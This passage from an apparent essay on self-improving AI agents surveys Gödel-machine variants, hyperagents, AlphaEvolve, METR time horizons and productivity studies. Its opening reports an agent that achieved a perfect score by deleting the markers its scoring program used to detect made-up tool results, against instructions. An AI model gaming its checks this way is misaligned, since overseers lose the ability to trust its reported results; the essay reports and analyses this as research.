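The researchers then made fixing this fault the new target, scoring agents on how rarely they made up a tool's results. Many of the resulting agents improved. But one got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results, against its instructions. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

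The second case is more worrying for step 4 because the agent disabled the measurement meant to show whether it had improved. It could do this because it had access to the markers. The more of itself a system can edit, the more ways it has to fake an improvement, so designers have good reason to keep the scoring outside its control, which also leaves the most important judgement to people.

### Choosing agents by their descendants

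The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that scores well on programming tasks will also be good at improving itself, since editing its own code is a programming task. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

The Huxley machine judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and everything descended from it. Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks, but its descendants solve only 20 of 100. Agent B solves 8 of 20, and its descendants solve 60 of 100. A has the higher score of its own, but its clade has solved 25% of its tasks and B's has solved 57%, so the Huxley machine would usually develop B. It chooses partly at random, with more randomness for clades with few results, so that a few failures don't rule out an agent.

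*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this selection method but changes how the agent works out what to fix. In the earlier systems, each edit responds to a single failure. The Mendel machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

A simplified mathematical model explains why this should help. Suppose a scaffold needs L abilities, d of them are faulty, and each task depends on k of them. The chance of solving a task is then

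((L − d)/L)^k

If an agent has 20 abilities and each task requires four, it solves about 32% of its tasks when five abilities are faulty and about 66% when two are. After a single failure, any of the four abilities that the task required could be at fault. If a second task fails for the same reason, the fault must be among the abilities that both tasks use, which might be only one or two. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons like these make a successful repair more likely if the evidence is sound.

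In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the Mendel machine raised the Polyglot score of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. They note that this is higher than the score of GPT-5, a far larger model. The comparison favors the smaller model because its scaffold had evolved through self-modification, while GPT-5's score came from a public leaderboard. But a gain of more than 40 points from the scaffold alone is large, and it shows that a good model in a poor scaffold can have a lot of unused ability.

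### Hyperagents

None of these systems can fully rewrite its own improvement procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, people wrote the instructions for the model that diagnoses failures, and those instructions never change. These systems are also specific to programming. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it wouldn't make the agent any better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this restriction. The work, done largely at Meta, appeared in March and was revised in November. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The system keeps the archive but drops the handwritten diagnosis. At the start, the meta agent is given the locations of the code and earlier results, the number of rounds left, and a simple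 instruction to modify any part of the code. The model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, the budget and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents remain fixed.

#### Results in programming, paper review and robotics

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people designed specifically for programming. The researchers then had hyperagents work on two other tasks at once. The agents predicted whether an AI conference had accepted a paper, and they wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. They practised on rewards for walking forward, and were finally tested on writing a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

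The table gives the median test score of five runs, where higher is better.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with its instructions rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
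| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |

In the robot experiment, the existing reward is based on height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. The hyperagents' rewards usually taught it to jump, a non-obvious solution because the robot must first crouch and briefly lose height.

The paper-review result is less impressive than a rise from zero to 0.71 suggests. A coin flip would score about 0.5. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early progress came from fixing this. The decisions were also public, so the underlying model may have memorized some of them. The hyperagents had higher median scores than the version that people had adapted to the task by rewriting its instructions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Doing about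 as well as that version is still useful, because nobody had to adapt the hyperagents by hand.

#### Transfer to mathematics grading

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a meta agent that had learned to make improvements in one field could make them in another. They took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce better graders. The researchers kept the meta agent fixed during these rounds to measure what it had learned before. They recorded the gain in accuracy from the first grader to the best one, and ran every combination of old and new parts five times.

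| Part carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the meta agent. This is learning to learn, because a better way of making improvements carried over to a field the hyperagent had never seen and worked there. It is also the best evidence in this line of work that step 4 can apply to the improvement procedure as well as to the tools. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

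The features that carried over are fairly ordinary, much like the notes an engineer would keep. The hyperagents had built a record of how each version performed and a memory for conclusions. According to the meta agent's notes from one run, version 55 predicted paper decisions with 63% accuracy but rejected too many good papers. Later changes overcorrected, and version 66 accepted 94% of papers, with accuracy falling to 52%. The meta agent used these notes to plan the next change. The unimproved meta agent was a weak baseline because it had very little guidance.

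The advantage also shrinks with time. After 200 rounds in which the whole hyperagent could change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached an accuracy of 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier experience seems to have helped them improve sooner, but it didn't clearly raise the accuracy they could eventually reach. If self-improvement were accelerating, the experienced hyperagents should have pulled further ahead.

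Hyperagents can also improve slightly on good human work. They raised the accuracy of an existing human-designed grader from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark.

#### Letting the agent choose its own parents

In a further experiment, hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which the other experiments keep fixed. They began with random choice and soon reinvented a standard method that balances choosing successful agents against choosing those rarely chosen before. The average test score over paper review and robotics was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the hyperagents' rules and 0.53 with the handmade rule. These differences are too small to be certain of the order. Step 1 of the argument predicts that learned components will beat handmade ones, but in this case they haven't yet.

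Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they treat as a long-term aim.

### Where the gains stop

In the hyperagent experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and that a system which also generated new tasks, Clune's third pillar, might continue to improve for longer. The frozen model may also be limiting progress. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but once the tools work well and the instructions are clear, there is less left to fix. The mathematical model behind the Mendel machine includes such a limit, because progress ends when d reaches zero.

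Putting a different model into the same scaffold is one way to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents. The first row for each benchmark shows the model that solved the tasks during the run.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
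| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold clearly also helps models other than the one it evolved with. The newer Claude gained even more from it than the original model did, although it had done no better in the starting scaffold. This is probably because the starting scaffold overwrote a whole file to change one line, which is a serious handicap for any model in a large project, and removing it allowed the newer model's greater ability to raise its score.

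On Polyglot, the gains mostly disappear. The evolved scaffold raised each Claude model's score by just over one percentage point, or about three of the 225 tasks. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but it is very weak. The scaffold seems to have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score by 17.8 points, slightly more than the whole evolutionary run had.

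The agents' gains also carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. Practice on large, messy projects apparently produced more general tools than practice on short exercises.

Part of an evolved scaffold's advantage may also come from using more computing power. Making several attempts and choosing the best one raises scores, as it did for AlphaCode, but each attempt costs money. Zhang and colleagues note in *Hyperagents* that they compare methods by the number of rounds rather than by computation, and that evolved agents can call the model more often. Their runs of 100 rounds used about 84 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A fairer test would give the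 old and new scaffolds the same budget for each task.

Rewriting the scaffold can double the score or better when the scaffold is holding the model back. Otherwise, nearly all the difference comes from the model, which these agents can't change. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the agent rewrite the code that trains its model as a next step, but they left this for future work because of the computation it needs.

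### AlphaEvolve and the systems that train the model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, comes closer to the training process, but it mainly edits programs that people give it rather than its own code. A person marks the parts of a working program that it may change and supplies a second program to score the results. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes, and an evolutionary search keeps the better versions and builds on them.

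AlphaEvolve has improved some of the programs in Google's own computing systems. According to the *AlphaEvolve* report (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of their successors.

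This is the kind of loop that step 4 describes, and it reaches a layer that the self-editing scaffolds don't. The savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but the effect is very small as recursive self-improvement. Ten such savings in a row would shorten training by less than 10%, and faster training doesn't by itself produce a better programmer. People also chose the targets and decided what to deploy.

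The targets suited the method unusually well because a computer can quickly check whether a new version of a calculation is faster and gives the same results as the old one. A change meant to make Gemini better at programming is much harder to test because every trial requires training a model, which is also what limits the outer loop in meta-learning.

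## Benchmark measurements of autonomous programming and of learning new tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and a score such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% on SWE-bench doesn't show how much of a programmer's job its agents could do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a system by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the system can complete.

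### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, describes the procedure:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
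2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success for each task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

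p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The system then has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 20% chance on one that takes eight hours, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. On this curve it would be about 73 seconds.

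A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a measured horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR wants long tasks to be more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

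### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, an increase from 170. The table combines its values with two later ones.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
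| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | – |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos Preview figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions from that month, so the 2025 values in the table are probably a little high.

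The doubling time depends a lot on the starting year. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no uncertainty range for it. Anthropic's later estimate is about four months.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it has been 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The original GPT-4's horizon is 35% shorter on the new tasks and GPT-5's is 55% longer, so the line between them is steeper. METR thinks this is because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

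Errors in the human times seem to affect the growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, however, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time as well.

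### When the tasks run out

To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this set, so the Mythos Preview figure is a lower bound.

Measurement became harder with Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

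Harder tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and third-hand, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

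The new tests also include work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Step 3 of the argument depends on skill at checkable problems carrying over to work like this, and so far it seems to carry over poorly to some of it.

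### Extending the trend to a month of work

A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the 16 hours of Mythos Preview. Since log₂(10) is about 3.3, the horizon has to double 3.3 times to get there. A 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings. Starting from mid-March 2026, the three growth rates give these dates:

| Doubling time | Working week | Working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | mid-July 2026 | early January 2027 |
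| 4 months | late August 2026 | late April 2027 |
| 7 months | late December 2026 | late February 2028 |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If Astra's horizon is about a week, the four-month rate has fitted best so far, though the one-week figure comes from different tasks.

This calculation illustrates how much the growth rate matters, but it would make a poor forecast. The starting value is a lower bound because the test was too easy to measure the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the dates calculated with a four-month doubling time by almost five months in either direction. The calculation also assumes a constant growth rate, which isn't guaranteed. Even if the dates are right, they mark when a system completes half of some well-defined tasks of that length. On the curve with b = 1, a system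 with a 50% horizon of one month has an 80% horizon of only a week. Serious forecasts start from the same trend but add many more assumptions.

### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

In SWE-bench, the system receives the code of an open-source Python project and a description of what is wrong, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems that programmers reviewed for fairness.

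Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions.

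That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a system that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that scores well above 84% may therefore have memorized what the tests require. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability usefully, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September.

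Older results still have some value after the audit. Faulty tests lower every agent's score, and neither they nor memorised solutions can easily explain how much the Darwin Gödel Machine improved while using the same model. Both problems matter much more when two leading models are a few points apart.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the harder SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its problems need longer changes across more files, and the best models initially solved about 23% of the public ones. The benchmark still depends on hidden tests, and the difficulty of the problems is not evidence that those tests are fair.

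### Building whole programs

A programmer who fixes a bug works within thousands of decisions that other people have already made, while one who builds a program from nothing has to make those decisions. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, sort tasks by how much code they involve, from a single function to a whole project. They point out that many popular benchmark tasks involve writing one function with a fairly difficult algorithm. Contest problems are similar, whereas most commercial software has simple logic spread over many files.

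Some newer benchmarks test whether models can build whole programs. In Vibe Code Bench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, models build web applications. Two good versions of an application may have different buttons in different places, so it is hard to grade them against a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Instead, another AI model tries to use the finished application and judges each step.

The judge can be wrong as well. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) includes a task in which agents try to improve such a judge, built on a small Google model. It then compares the judge's verdicts with people's on 205 steps in 24 applications. The best version agreed with people on 81.5% of the steps, while the highest agreement between two people was 93.6%. A judge built on a stronger model might do better, but a score from a judge that gets nearly one step in five wrong can't distinguish between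 two good programmers, human or AI. The disagreement between people is harder to remove because it comes partly from different interpretations of the request.

### ARC-AGI and learning on the spot

Most programming benchmarks can't separate learning from recall. ARC-AGI is probably the best-known attempt to test learning itself. Each puzzle in its first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes very little outside knowledge.

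When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, language models scored below 10% on it. Less than a year later, Google reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The best AI score at release was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

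On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains the 37-point difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It ran the same model in two scaffolds. The standard one works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation uses it for comparisons. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A player in a long game has to keep track of what it has already found out, and the more specialised scaffold apparently makes this much easier.

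The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5. The 99.9% score is more useful to a customer who wants to know what a complete system can do, because customers normally get the model and its scaffold together.

Both scores are good evidence that in-context learning can be real learning, because a model that gets no instructions can't win an unfamiliar game by remembering the solution. They support the route claim more directly than a high SWE-bench score does. But the games are small, the feedback comes quickly, and companies can train their models on similar games. Good scores also don't show that the same ability makes Astra a good programmer.

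### Research on language models as a test

The Vals RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index tests something closer to step 4. An agent works without help on a research problem from language model development, with limited computing power and 12 to 30 hours. Each of the four tasks is scored on a scale where 0 is the starting point, 0.5 is a reference result that Vals AI chose, and 1 is the theoretical best. The index is the average of the four scores.

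The table shows the best results as of October 2026. The first two rows are in bits per byte, which is the amount of storage, or of uncertainty about the next character, per byte of text. Lower is better in those rows.

| Task | Start | Reference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.24 | 1.25 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Train a small language model | 1.37 bits per byte | 0.85 | 0.82 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
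| Improve an AI judge of web applications | 50% agreement | 93.6% | 81.5% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Train an existing model to answer finance questions | 35.4% correct | 59.4% | 44.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Claude Fable 5.2 averages about 0.38 across its four scores, and Claude Opus 5.5 averages about 0.37. GPT-6 Astra has an index of 0.27. Progress between generations is very uneven. Opus 5.5 scored 0.53 at training a small model, up from 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, but it did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 at improving the judge.

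Three agents beat the reference on training a small model, the only task where any agent did. The reference is a 2019 network that trained for 175 hours on one of Google's early AI chips, whereas the agents' programs trained for 30 minutes on a much newer chip. Vals AI says that the two set-ups don't match, so the comparison is rough. The leading agents succeeded by combining and tuning published techniques. This is useful engineering, but it provides little support for step 2 of the argument, which requires learning algorithms that people haven't found.

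The finance task is the closest to self-improvement, because the agent has to change a model's behaviour and may retrain its weights. Of the 27 models tested, 20 scored zero, meaning they submitted a model no better than the one they were given. Gemini 3.8 Flash's training reduced its model's performance from 35.4% to 3.5%. It had checked that the training ran and that simulated tool calls went through, but these checks barely tested whether the answers were right.

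Claude Opus 5 did much better by looking for a specific fault. It found that the original model left out required information in about 84% of its early calls to a search tool, and it wrote training examples to correct this, which raised accuracy to 42.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original weights with better instructions. This scored 40.0%, so here too, changing the text given to the model was nearly as effective as changing its weights.

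Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all used stronger models to produce their training examples, but a company can't do this when training its strongest model.

Zitong Yang doubted that self-improving AI can judge its own results well enough. The index gives a more mixed picture. When identical versions of its judge got different scores, Qwen 3.8 Max began testing unchanged copies alongside new ones to measure the noise. Vals AI considers this sort of checking the agents' greatest strength in research. Their main weakness was choosing what to work on. On the compression task, for example, Opus 5 spent much of its time refining one family of methods after the gains had become small. Each model had only one run per task, so small differences between models mean very little.

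### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark tasks mostly lack the ambiguity that is common in real requests. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check, so that they are fair to both people and machines. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will replace workers. Many of his examples come from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests.

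METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee who already knows the project would need less time for the same job, so a 16-hour horizon could represent much less than two days of that employee's work.

Benchmarks also largely omit maintenance. Gu and colleagues describe how programmers restructure working code to make it easier to read and extend, which tests can't easily measure because the program should behave as before. They also mention a move from one version of the programming language Scala to the next that took a year and required changes to the software's design. Banks still depend heavily on programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960, partly because the old code is hard to understand and misunderstanding it is dangerous.

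A system with a 50% success rate is still useful to a researcher who can easily check its answers and try again. For a bank, where a failure could lose customers' money, even 99% may be too low, and METR can't measure reliability at that level.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own researchers without human help. Between March and October 2026, the share completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon for this work is therefore roughly two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's newest tests. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

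In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data like these that the benchmark charts badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He is clearly right about what AI can do, but the growth rate is less certain. If success falls with task length along the curve with b = 1, the rise from 23% to 46% means that the horizon became 2.9 times as long in seven months, doubling every four to five months. Naam finds much slower growth in the 80% horizon from June to October.

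Evidence from other fields doesn't settle the disagreement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas like self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fast doubling time on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve at the rest of a programmer's job.

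## AI-written software in real use, including the software that builds AI

Programmers now use AI on much of the work that benchmarks leave out, such as old code, vague requests and changes that colleagues have to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. How much they gain is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how long the same person would have taken on the same task without AI.

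### METR's trial with experienced developers

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning AI use at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

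The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Their mistake about whether AI had helped is a good reason to be careful with any self-reported figure in this field.

The trial was small, and the developers already knew their projects very well, so an assistant could help them less than it might help a newcomer. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The participant also held back large, open-ended new work, where AI might have helped more, because it was hard to define clearly enough for the study.

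METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports the results, which cover more than 800 tasks. The table compares these results with those of the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
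| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The direction has changed, but both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI making no difference. METR considers the follow-up unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some people refused to take part. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people for work without AI.

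Agents also complicate this kind of trial, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on something else while waiting can't easily say how long the first task took.

In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. On one version of the question, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The trial in which AI slowed developers down was under way in March 2025. The survey and the trial involved different people, so both results could be right, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

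### A company that tried to double its output

He and colleagues studied a whole company for more than two years. The unnamed company sells software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which other engineers normally review before it is merged.

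The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 2.09 times. Much else changed in that time, so He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after he or she began to use it. Their preferred model amounts to

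log(y) = a + m + b × A + c × log(1 + L)

where y is the number of pull requests that a developer writes in a month, a is a constant for that developer, and m is a constant for that month. A is 1 if the developer uses AI that month and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before. The constant m absorbs everything that affects all developers at once, such as holidays or a reorganisation.

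At the usage levels of April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46, so the main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% and the rest of the doubling came from the general trend at the company. Starting to use AI accounts for a jump of about 12%, and the rest of the 46% came as developers used it more.

The 46% estimate could be too low or too high. If better models helped everyone in the same month, the constant m absorbs part of AI's effect. But developers chose how much to use AI, and productive people may simply have used it more. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, and they are more confident about the effect's direction than its size.

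The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a public target gives them a reason to. They did work about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This difference may partly explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, gained nothing in the first trial. It is also a reason for caution about any claim that covers software "in any domain", because much of the world's important software is old.

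He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable case. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, and average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. That is roughly $19 per pull request, so the tool's cost was a minor obstacle compared with the reviewers' time.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
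| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. Quality didn't obviously suffer, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. But that measure misses hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code, which can take years to become apparent.

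Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. One would expect the opposite, because newcomers are more likely to misunderstand a project.

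### Why more code need not mean more finished software

A pull request is only a piece of a program. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured AI's effect on both coding and finished software, as MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

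A simple calculation shows how the first two figures can both be right. Suppose that writing code is a share s of the work of a release, and that AI makes this part k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

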